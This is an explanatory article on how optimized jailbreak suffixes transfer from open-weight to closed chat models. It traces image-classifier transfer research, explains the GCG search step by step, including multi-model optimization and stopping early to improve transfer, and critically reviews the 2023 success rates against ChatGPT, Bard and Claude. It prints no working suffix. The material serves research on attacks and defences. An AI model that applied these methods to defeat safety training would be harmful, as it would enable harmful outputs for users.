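# Transfer of optimized jailbreak suffixes from open-weight to closed language models, and its decline

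## What image attacks led researchers to expect

A jailbreak suffix is a short string of text, often gibberish to a human reader, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make a chatbot answer when it would otherwise refuse. A search algorithm produces the string by testing many small changes on a model whose internals the attacker can inspect. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported that suffixes they had found on freely downloadable models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and, far less often, Claude, although they could not see the internals of any of the three. They called this surprising, but it had ten years of precedent, mostly from programs that label pictures, and they asked what it would mean if language models followed the same pattern.

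### The basic terms

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. A model trained only on internet text readily produces objectionable material, because that text contains a lot of it. Developers therefore train the model further to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests, which makes it a safety-trained chat model. Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can run an open-weight model and calculate how each change in the input affects its output. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can only send it text and read the replies.

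In computer security, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system under attack, including its weights, while a black-box attacker knows little. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) considers a strict black-box case in which the attacker cannot even send queries to the system. The attacker must instead build the attack on a stand-in, called the source model or surrogate, and then try it on the target model. An attack transfers if it works on a target that was not used to build it.

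*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) also uses "transfer" to describe a suffix working on requests other than the one it was optimized for. The older name for a suffix's ability to work on many different requests is universality. A universal suffix may not transfer between models, since it could make one model comply with every request and have no effect on any other. Zou and colleagues aimed for both properties at once with their search algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

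### Transfer between image classifiers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a neural network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label. They found such a change every time, usually too faint to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

They then tested whether images altered to fool one network would also fool others. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. When they altered test images just enough to fool one network every time, a network of the same design trained on the other half misclassified 5.9% of them. Random noise of about the same strength gave an error rate of 2.4%, so the alterations barely transferred. Enlarging them from a standard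 deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, while noise of that strength still gave only 2.7%. A network of a different size, trained on the same half as the first network, misclassified 98% of the images with enlarged alterations. From the start, then, transfer increased with how much the two networks had in common and with how far the attacker went beyond the minimum needed to fool the source.

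Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, widened the test to methods with little resemblance to one another. Adversarial digits made for a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fooled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. Neural networks held out much better as targets, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source. (The comparison is not quite like for like, since the attack on decision trees made much smaller changes than the others.)

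The same paper has the result most similar to the later attack on chatbots. Papernot and colleagues had Amazon's and Google's commercial services train digit classifiers, sent each classifier 800 queries, and trained a local model to copy the answers. Adversarial examples built on the copy then fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. These rates are very high, but the attackers had deliberately made the source model resemble the target. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, explains that an attacker who trains a model independently relies somewhat on luck for transfer, while one who trains it to mimic the target can raise the success rate with more effort.

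These experiments all used small pictures of digits, and any wrong answer counted as success. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and separated two goals that earlier work had mostly not distinguished. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. They used 100 photographs and five well-known networks. They optimized each attack on either one network or four at once, and always tested it on a network they had left out.

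| Attacker's goal | Optimized on | Success on a network left out |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | one network | 61–95% |
| Any wrong label | four networks | 94–100% |
| A chosen wrong label | one network | 0–4% |
| A chosen wrong label | four networks | 11–46% |

Liu and colleagues also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial service, without knowing anything about its models or training data. When they built targeted images using four networks, Clarifai gave 76% of the images labels unrelated to their true content, but gave only 18% labels close to the chosen one. When they used a single network, only 2% got labels close to the chosen one. The researchers judged these matches by eye.

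A jailbreak resembles a targeted image attack, which must produce a chosen label, more than an untargeted one, which can produce any wrong label. The attacker wants an answer to a specific request, so a suffix that only confuses the chat model fails. The comparison is imperfect because many differently worded answers would satisfy the attacker, while a targeted image attack must produce one label out of a thousand. Still, the ImageNet results gave researchers reason to expect little transfer from suffixes optimized on one model and considerably more from suffixes optimized on several, as those of Zou and colleagues were.

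### Why attacks transfer

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the first explanation of transfer, attributing it to the linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model, many tiny input changes that all line up with the weights add up to a large change in the output. Models trained for the same task tend to arrive at similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights will roughly line up with another's. Later accounts agreed that the models resemble each other but disagreed about how.

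In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for an explanation of transfer in the decision boundary, the surface in input space where a model's label changes. For each image of a digit, they first collected as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as they could that fooled the source network, the one used to craft them. On simple networks they found about 44 per image, of which about 25 also fooled a second network. On convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the counts fell to about 15 and 2.

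They then found that, for most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than an ordinary image was to either, so a perturbation that goes a little past the first boundary will usually cross the second as well. Even adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data as a defence, moved the boundary too little to prevent this. It widened the average gap from 0.32 to 0.63, but reaching the source model's boundary took a perturbation of 1.64, and the attack was allowed up to 5.

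*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) restates the boundary account for a single adversarial example, which transfers if and only if the original and altered inputs lie on different sides of a boundary in the target model. This is close to a definition of transfer, and it does not explain why separately trained models should have boundaries in nearly the same place.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. It defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. With labels *y* of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if *y·f(x)* is positive on average, meaning that it helps predict the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed to each input. Some features are useful but not robust.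 They are real patterns in the data, too faint or too strange for people to notice, and ordinary training rewards a model for using them. Two models trained on similar data will learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that flips one of these shared features misleads both models.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture a wrong label by a fixed rule, perturbed the picture until a standard network assigned it that label, and kept the wrong label. To a person, every picture in the new training set looks mislabelled. A fresh network trained only on this set still classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, against 95.3% after normal training. The perturbations had therefore added something useful for recognizing real pictures. The researchers then trained five network designs on such a set.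 The original network's adversarial examples transferred more often to the designs that did better on ordinary pictures. Five designs is a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that adversarial examples may have other causes too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that these non-robust features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, and uses the connection to build targeted attacks that transfer.

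Demontis and colleagues offer something easier to measure. A model's loss is the number that says how wrong its answer is, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change of input makes the answer worse fastest. Suppose the attacker takes a step of length ε along the source's gradient. To a first approximation, the target's loss then rises by

ε × (size of the target's gradient) × cos θ,

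where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If source and target are the same model, the cosine is 1 and the attack has its full white-box effect. If the gradients are perpendicular, nothing transfers. They add a third quantity, the amount by which the source's loss changes when someone retrains the source on a fresh sample of data. When it changes a lot, the search tends to settle on a quirk of that one source. Simpler models vary less and so tend to make better sources, and they also tend to have smaller gradients, which makes them harder targets. The comparison only holds between models of the same type. Experiments on digits, faces and Android malware bore the analysis out.

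The ImageNet results fit the formula poorly. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular to one another, yet most non-targeted examples transferred. Their perturbations were large, probably well beyond the range where a first-order approximation can be trusted, and their plots showed that the networks' decision boundaries lined up even though the gradients did not. For large networks, then, gradient alignment explains at most part of why attacks transfer.

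The formula shows that transfer can fall for two separate reasons. The target may have become harder to attack by any route, which shows in the size of its gradient, or it may have become less like the source, which shows in the angle. A transfer rate alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

### Evidence that pointed the other way

Tramèr and colleagues showed that the second reason is enough. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. Then they altered two pixels at the centre of every image so that the product of their values identified the digit, which a quadratic model can use but a linear one cannot. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not work on the other. The dataset was artificial, and the researchers left open whether real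 data ever behave like this.

Audio optimized to make one speech recognizer transcribe a chosen sentence generally fails on another. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah and colleagues (2022) traced this failure to several parts of the recognition process, including the size of the vocabulary and the length of the output. Chat models also produce long sequences from a large vocabulary, so in this respect speech recognition is arguably a better guide to them than image classification is.

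The evidence from text was mixed. Searching for attacks is much harder in text than in images because tokens, unlike pixel values, can't be adjusted gradually, and Zou and colleagues note that some earlier researchers had failed to find reliable attacks by automatic search. Some of the attacks that were found did transfer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace et al., 2019) found short strings that set off racist output in a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the strings also worked on a larger version. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones et al., 2023) tested a set of three-token prompts from GPT-2 on OpenAI's later davinci-002, and about half worked there too. In both cases the source and target models came from the same company, and GPT-2 had no refusal training for an attack to overcome.

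### The forecast in three parts

The prediction that language models would prove vulnerable in the same way as image classifiers combined three claims, and in early 2023 the evidence was much stronger for some than for others.

1. *Automatic search can find suffixes that work on safety-trained models.* The image record could not have been clearer, since Szegedy and colleagues never failed to find an adversarial example. The record for text leaned the other way. An attacker with full access to the weights can settle the matter directly.

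2. *Suffixes found on open-weight models also work on closed ones.* Here the image results supported a conditional yes, with good odds for an attacker who optimizes on several sources or on a source that imitates the target, and poor odds otherwise. The claim fails if closed models refuse about as often with the suffix as without it.

3. *Suffixes keep transferring as models change.* Almost nothing tested this. The image studies compared models of the same period, generally trained for the same task on the same kind of data, and every theory of transfer made it depend on some resemblance between source and target that nobody had promised would last. Zou and colleagues could fairly point out that adversarial attacks on vision systems were still everywhere after a decade of work on defences, but that is a fact about vulnerability, and a model can stay vulnerable to direct attack while attacks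 built elsewhere stop reaching it.

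## How a suffix is optimized on open models

In June 2023, automatic search still looked too weak to defeat safety training, even for an attacker who had the model's weights. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two of the best existing text attacks on Vicuna, an open-weight chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. Each attack could choose up to 30 tokens and had an easy goal, to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time. When they attacked similar models that also accept images, altering only the image, they succeeded every time.

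### Why text is harder to search than pixels

In an attack on an image, the gradient shows how to adjust every pixel at once, and a few hundred small adjustments are usually enough. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted gradually. However, a language model turns each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and its calculations from there are smooth, so an attacker can work out how the embedding should change. Zou and colleagues found it almost trivial to attack a model by changing the embeddings directly. But the altered vector generally matches no real token, and a chatbot accepts only text.

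The chat format is a further obstacle. The software around a chat model inserts markers after the user's message to show that the model's turn has begun, so the attacker never controls the last tokens before the reply. Earlier attacks mostly relied on controlling those tokens.

A success rate of 8% might mean that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues made a set of puzzles with known solutions. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce a particular, very unlikely token, then tested the attacks on the same task. ARCA, the search method from Jones and colleagues' work on auditing, solved 11.1% of the puzzles, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. If an attack misses solutions known to exist, its failure against a model is no evidence that the model is safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better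 search would break text-only models too. Carlini and Nasr were on the team that then produced GCG.

### The objective

A search needs a number to minimize. Zou and colleagues used one that falls as the model becomes more likely to open its reply with a chosen phrase. They targeted the opening rather than a complete harmful answer because many different answers would satisfy the attacker, and each fits only one request. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse baking advice. For the request "Tell me how to bake bread", the attacker searches for a suffix that makes the model begin with "Sure, here is how to bake bread". A model that begins this way will probably go on to give the recipe.

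Write *x* for the whole input, including the suffix, and *t*₁ to *tₙ* for the tokens of the desired opening. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

*L*(*x*) = −[log *p*(*t*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) + … + log *p*(*tₙ* | *x*, *t*₁, …, *tₙ*₋₁)]

Each probability is calculated as if the model had already produced the earlier tokens of the opening. For example, if the target were only four tokens ("Sure", the comma, "here" and "is") and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the probability of all four in a row would be 0.324. The loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, would be about 1.13. If the model were certain to open this way, the loss would be 0.

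The loss predicts success imperfectly because it weights every token equally, although the first matters most. Suppose another suffix gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98. Its loss is lower, about 0.98, but if the remaining 0.6 at the first position belongs to "Sorry", the model will usually refuse. In a search on Llama 2 that *AmpleGCG* (2024) tracks step by step, some suffixes with a low loss failed because the loss on the first token had stayed high, while many with a higher loss worked. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, also found that the first token was the hardest part of the target to optimize.

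Zou and colleagues made the target repeat the request instead of using "Sure" alone, because a suffix could raise the probability of "Sure" by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. Repeating the request doesn't always keep the model on topic. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) ran GCG on two Qwen2.5 models, and the models complied, but with material about Marvel characters or fitness tips.

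### One step of the search

In the 2023 experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens. The search starts from filler, such as a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token per step. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 640,000 single-token swaps at each step. Finding the best one by testing them all would mean running the model on every swap, so GCG uses the gradient to guess which swaps are worth testing.

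To have a gradient at all, the choice of token must become something that can vary smoothly. GCG represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. As Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT*, multiplying this vector by the model's table of embeddings gives the same result as looking the token up in the table, and a multiplication, unlike a lookup, has a gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector has one entry *g* for each token in the vocabulary. To a first approximation, replacing token *a* with token *b* changes the loss by

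*g_b* − *g_a*.

A single backward pass therefore gives estimates for all 640,000 swaps. At each position, GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the most negative entries, leaving a shortlist of 5,120 swaps.

These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas a swap replaces a whole token. Zou and colleagues call the gradients "highly noisy". GCG therefore uses them only to make the shortlist. It draws 512 of the 5,120 swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix to calculate the true loss, and starts the next step from the suffix with the lowest loss. In the bread example, a swap that raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.7 and left the other tokens alone would lower the loss from 1.13 to 0.79. The loss can occasionally go up, because the published algorithm makes the best of the 512 swaps even if none improves on the current suffix.

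The method is called greedy because it always takes the best swap it tests, coordinate because it changes one position at a time, and gradient because it uses gradients to shortlist swaps. A run of 500 steps tests 256,000 suffixes, fewer than a single exhaustive step would need. There are roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so the search can't be expected to find the best one. The result also depends on the starting text. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, and prompts they optimized in parallel often finished with drastically different losses.

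### How GCG differs from earlier methods

Most of these parts already existed. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) had combined the gradient shortlist with exact evaluation, but to find out what language models know rather than to attack them. With trigger words from this search, the language model RoBERTa sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for a handwritten prompt. Almost the only difference between the two methods is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions at once.

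Two other methods try to get around the fact that text is made of discrete tokens. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, which gives each position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, adjusts the probabilities by ordinary gradient descent, and draws real tokens from them at the end. GBDA was very effective against classifiers and cut the language model BERT's accuracy on a news-sorting task from 95% to 2.5%. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which keeps a freely varying embedding for each position. At every step, PEZ finds the nearest real tokens, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the free embeddings. It replaces the embeddings with real tokens only at the end of the search.

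Zou and colleagues compared all four methods on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 20 tokens and 500 steps for each. They wrote the benchmark AdvBench for this comparison, with two kinds of task. In one, the attacker's tokens made up the entire message, and the model had to output a given harmful string word for word. The strings averaged 16 tokens. In the other, the attacker appended a suffix to a harmful request. Any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success, and people judged the doubtful cases. The last two columns below show how often a single suffix, optimized on 25 requests, worked on 100 new ones.

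| Method | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama 2 | New requests, Vicuna | New requests, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

(Elsewhere in the paper the 57% appears as 55%.) AutoPrompt and GCG were both allowed 512 tests per step and differ only slightly in design, so the gap between them on exact strings is striking. Part of the gap may come from the settings, because AutoPrompt changes only one position per step, and a shortlist of 256 gives it only 256 different swaps to test.

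AutoPrompt did as well as GCG on ordinary requests to Vicuna. ARCA, a refinement of AutoPrompt, had succeeded only 8% of the time on the same family of models shortly before. The tasks were different, since Carlini and colleagues wanted a toxic phrase in the middle of a harmless conversation, but the contrast suggests that much of the success on Vicuna came from aiming for an affirmative opening. GCG's better search mattered more on Llama 2.

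These results confirmed the first part of the forecast, that automatic search can defeat safety training, for two open models of 2023. How often it succeeds depends heavily on the judge. Liu, Xie and colleagues ran a multi-request version of GCG, also for 500 steps, on requests from HarmBench, a later benchmark with its own classifier as judge. It succeeded on 19.5% of the test requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, far below the earlier 84%, but on 84.4% on Mistral-Instruct, another open model. The requests also differed, so the judge may not account for the whole drop.

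Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give a cleaner comparison because they judged the same attacks in two ways. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, GCG succeeded 93.3% of the time when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 62.6% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge. On GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, GCG succeeded 4.0% of the time with GPT-4o as judge. Tan and colleagues attribute the drop to size. But the three models they tested also came from three different developers, and each run tested less than a tenth as many suffixes as the runs of 2023, so a longer search might have done considerably better.

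### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests, each with its own affirmative opening, and searched for one suffix that minimized the total. The steps are the same as before, except that GCG shortlists candidates using the sum of the gradients and chooses the one with the lowest total loss. They limited each gradient to a length of 1 before adding them, which keeps any single request from dominating the choice.

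They also found that the search works better when it starts with one request instead of all 25. It adds another request only once the suffix works on every request so far.

On Llama 2, the resulting suffix worked on 88% of the 25 requests used to optimize it and 84% of new ones, so it had hardly specialized. Suffixes optimized separately for individual requests worked only 56% of the time, even though each had to work on just one request. This may be because the shared search already has a suffix that works on nine requests when it adds the tenth, while each separate search starts from filler.

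A suffix optimized for a single request can also work on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) covers more than 1,000 such suffixes for Google's Gemma 2. Most of them worked on more than 2% of the other harmful requests in the test, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Optimizing over many requests makes a suffix much more likely to work broadly, but it does not make the suffix strong. In the 2026 experiments, a suffix optimized on 25 requests for the newer Llama-3.1-8B had an average harmfulness score of only 0.286 on those requests and 0.281 on new ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

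### One suffix for several models

To help the suffix transfer between models, the attacker adds up the losses over several source models as well as over the requests. The attacker hopes that a suffix that works on all of the source models relies on something other models share. The ImageNet experiments had given good reason for this hope.

Unlike with images, the source models must share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Each model's gradient has one entry per vocabulary token, so adding two gradients makes sense only if each entry stands for the same token in both. This constraint applies only to the search. The finished suffix is ordinary text, which the attacker can send to any model, whatever its tokenizer. An optimized embedding can't be reused this way, because other models have embeddings of different sizes and meanings.

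Zou and colleagues made three suffixes for their transfer tests. Two came from separate runs on both the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna. For the third, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another chat model. All four source models descend from LLaMA, so they share a tokenizer and are much less varied than the ImageNet networks. A suffix that works on all four might depend on something peculiar to the LLaMA family, and the summed loss would not show this.

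### Overfitting to the source models

During the 500-step run on all four models, Zou and colleagues also measured how often the current suffix worked on black-box models not used in the search. The loss fell steeply and the transfer rate rose during the first half of the run. After that, the loss kept falling slightly, but the transfer rate dropped. They interpreted this as possible overfitting, in which the suffix becomes too specific to the source models, and noted that stopping earlier could sometimes improve transfer. They plotted only one such run, so transfer may not peak at the halfway point in others.

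Wen and colleagues had seen something similar when they made prompts for an image generator. Longer prompts always scored better on the model used for the search, but the generated pictures did not keep improving, and about 16 tokens worked best.

This differs from the digit experiments of 2013, where larger alterations transferred much better. Enlarging an alteration moved the image deeper into the region where both networks were wrong, whereas extra steps of GCG leave the suffix at 20 tokens and fit those tokens more and more closely to the source models. A lower loss on the source models is therefore a good sign early in a run and possibly a bad one later, and an attacker without access to the target can't tell when this changes. Zou and colleagues chose the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps of each run, so at least the one from the four-model run was probably past the point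 of best transfer before they tried it on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

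## The 2023 test on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude

Zou and colleagues had not planned to test their suffixes on closed models. According to Carnegie Mellon University's news release *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had jailbroken an open-weight chatbot from Meta and were discussing the result when team member Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. To their surprise, it worked. They then tested the second part of the forecast properly, on five closed models from three companies.

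### The set-up

The 2023 test added each of three suffixes from the multi-model searches to 388 AdvBench requests that the searches had not used. Two of the suffixes were optimized only on Vicuna models, and the third on both Vicuna and Guanaco models.

Zou and colleagues wrote only 50 example requests by hand. They showed these, five at a time, to an uncensored model related to Vicuna and had it write similar ones. The 388 test requests therefore probably resemble the 25 used in the searches more closely than a varied set of real users' requests would, so they are a fairly easy test of universality.

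The five targets were:

- **GPT-3.5** (gpt-3.5-turbo), the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI replaces the model behind this name from time to time, so the name alone does not identify an exact version.
- **GPT-4** (gpt4-0314), the version from March 2023.
- **"Claude-1"**, which was in fact claude-instant-1, a faster and cheaper model than Anthropic's main Claude.
- **Claude 2**, which Anthropic had released only that month.
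- **PaLM-2**, the Google model on which Bard ran.

Zou and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the same input should always produce the same reply. They kept PaLM-2 at its default temperature of 0.9 because it gave harmful answers more often that way. They collected eight PaLM-2 replies to each input and counted a success if any of the eight complied. PaLM-2's rates are therefore not directly comparable with the others.

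Any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success, as in the tests on open models. For comparison, Zou and colleagues sent each request with no attack, and again with a plain English instruction to start the reply with "Sure, here's", a trick that people had already found by hand.

### The results

| Added to the request | Source models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
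| Nothing | none | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Sure, here's" instruction | none | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix (the better of two) | Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | Vicuna and Guanaco | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these suffixes works | Vicuna and Guanaco | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

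Without a suffix, the Claude models and PaLM-2 refused every request. GPT-4 answered 8.0% of the requests, or about 31, and GPT-3.5 answered about 7. Some of the attack's later successes on GPT-4 would therefore have happened without any suffix.

The "Sure, here's" instruction added four or five percentage points on the OpenAI models and nothing on the others. The optimized suffixes worked far better, which suggests that they aren't just garbled versions of this handwritten instruction, even though part of one suffix is almost readable and seems to tell the model to restate the request beginning with "Sure".

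A suffix optimized on Vicuna alone raised the attack success rate to about a third on both OpenAI models and, with eight tries per request, on PaLM-2. It had almost no effect on the Claude models. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the better of two suffixes.

Adding Guanaco to the search made the largest difference on Claude-1, where successes rose from about 10 to about 146. GPT-3.5 also became easier to attack, PaLM-2 slightly easier, and GPT-4 slightly harder. The ImageNet experiments had suggested that adding source models increases transfer, and the results for three of the five target models fit that fairly clearly. But only one suffix came from the larger set of source models. Separate runs of the search can produce suffixes of quite different quality, so the jump on Claude-1 may be partly due to a lucky run.

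Joining the three suffixes end to end raised the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it to 24.2% on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification instead of answering. The largest drop was on PaLM-2, from 36.1% to 14.4%, which they did not explain.

For the last row, they tried the three suffixes and the joined version on each request, stopping at the first success. Each request got up to four attempts (32 on PaLM-2), which raises the success rate even if no single suffix is stronger. The often-quoted 86.6% for GPT-3.5 comes from this row. An attacker with one short suffix and one try would have succeeded on fewer than half of the requests on every closed model in the table.

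The second part of the forecast clearly held for four of the five models, which, with the suffixes added, answered many requests they would otherwise have refused. It barely held for Claude 2, where all the suffixes together succeeded on about 8 of 388 requests, compared with none without an attack.

The same suffixes also worked on open models that were not used in the search. The success rate was close to 100% on several of them but markedly lower on ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese-English model. The Pythia-12B result is weak evidence of transfer, because the "Sure, here's" instruction alone also worked on it nearly every time. The suffixes transferred even to models that split text into entirely different tokens. They probably did not just exploit a peculiarity of the LLaMA family, since they also worked on unrelated models, both open and closed.

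### Figures that disagree

Several figures in the paper's text do not match its table. In the introduction, Zou and colleagues report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A few pages later, the rates are 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and a later summary gives "over 50%" for GPT-4, but the highest GPT-4 figure in the table is 46.9%. The figures for PaLM-2 (66%) and Claude 2 (2.1%) are the same throughout. Some numbers may be left over from an earlier run on the OpenAI models, but this is a guess.

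The text and the table also differ on which suffixes produced these rates. The passage with the 87.9% and 53.6% attributes all of the rates to suffixes optimized on Vicuna alone. In the table, such a suffix never worked on Claude 2 and worked 31.7% of the time on PaLM-2. The 2.1% for Claude 2 and 66% for PaLM-2 appear only in the row that also uses the Guanaco suffix and counts a success on any attempt.

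GPT-3.5 is the easiest target and Claude 2 the hardest in every set of figures. Because the sets differ, however, two later papers can quote different "GCG success rates on GPT-4" from the same source, and neither figure may be the success rate of a single suffix in one attempt.

### The evidence behind the three names

Most accounts of the paper mention ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, but the evidence for these three differs a good deal in kind.

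For ChatGPT, the suffixes' success rate was measured on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The project website's demonstrations were real GPT-3.5 replies, but Zou and colleagues obtained them through the API, the interface for programmers, and warned that the public chatbot might behave slightly differently.

The 66% rate was measured on PaLM-2, and there is no rate for Bard itself. The evidence from Bard is a screenshot and the full text of one reply to a deliberately outlandish request for a plan to destroy humanity. Bard gave three broad scenarios, one of which included an asteroid impact, then listed ways of *helping* humanity, apparently because it took some words in the suffix as further instructions. The reply was not a refusal, and a lenient judge would count it as compliance, so a reply could be scored a success with little in it.

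The Claude 2 example needed help from a person. Before sending the request with its suffix, the researchers drew Claude into a simple word game that replaced key terms in the request with other words. The example does not show how much the suffix contributed once the word game was in place. The automatic attack, which used the suffix alone, failed on about 98% of requests to Claude 2, so the screenshot does not show its usual result.

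The caption to the paper's opening figure describes "a single adversarial prompt" that "consistently circumvents" the safety training of ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Llama 2. Neither the table nor the replies printed in the appendix support this claim for any single suffix. In the appendix, ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 each received a different suffix.

In another manual test, on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers took the requests on which the attack had failed and had 30 seconds to reword each. Nearly all of them then succeeded, often after a change as small as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the suffix had already made GPT-3.5 more likely to comply, so only a small change to the request was needed. That may be right, but they give no figures for the reworded requests without a suffix, so the rewording alone could explain much of the success.

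### How Zou and colleagues read the results

The third part of the forecast was that suffixes would keep transferring as models changed. Zou and colleagues were more cautious about this than many who later cited them. They noticed that more recent models seemed harder to attack. The attacks succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and hardly ever on Claude 2. They wrote that this trend "speaks somewhat against" the prediction that adversarial attacks would keep defeating any safety-trained model.

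They also gave a reason to distrust the trend. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues noted that attacks on image classifiers often transfer much better from an imitation of the target, such as the copies Papernot and colleagues made of the Amazon and Google services. On this account, the rates on GPT-3.5 were unusually high because Vicuna resembled it, and the lower rates on other models might not reflect how robust those models were. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this by distilling GPT-4 and Claude in the same way and seeing whether the attack improved, but they did not run the test.

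The paper's table gives mixed support to the explanation that the suffixes transferred because Vicuna resembles ChatGPT. The Vicuna suffixes almost always failed on both Claude models, which fits. However, they worked just as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, although Vicuna was a copy of GPT-3.5. OpenAI made both models, so they may share enough for this not to matter. PaLM-2 has no known link to Vicuna, yet it complied with almost a third of requests, though it had eight chances to do so on each one.

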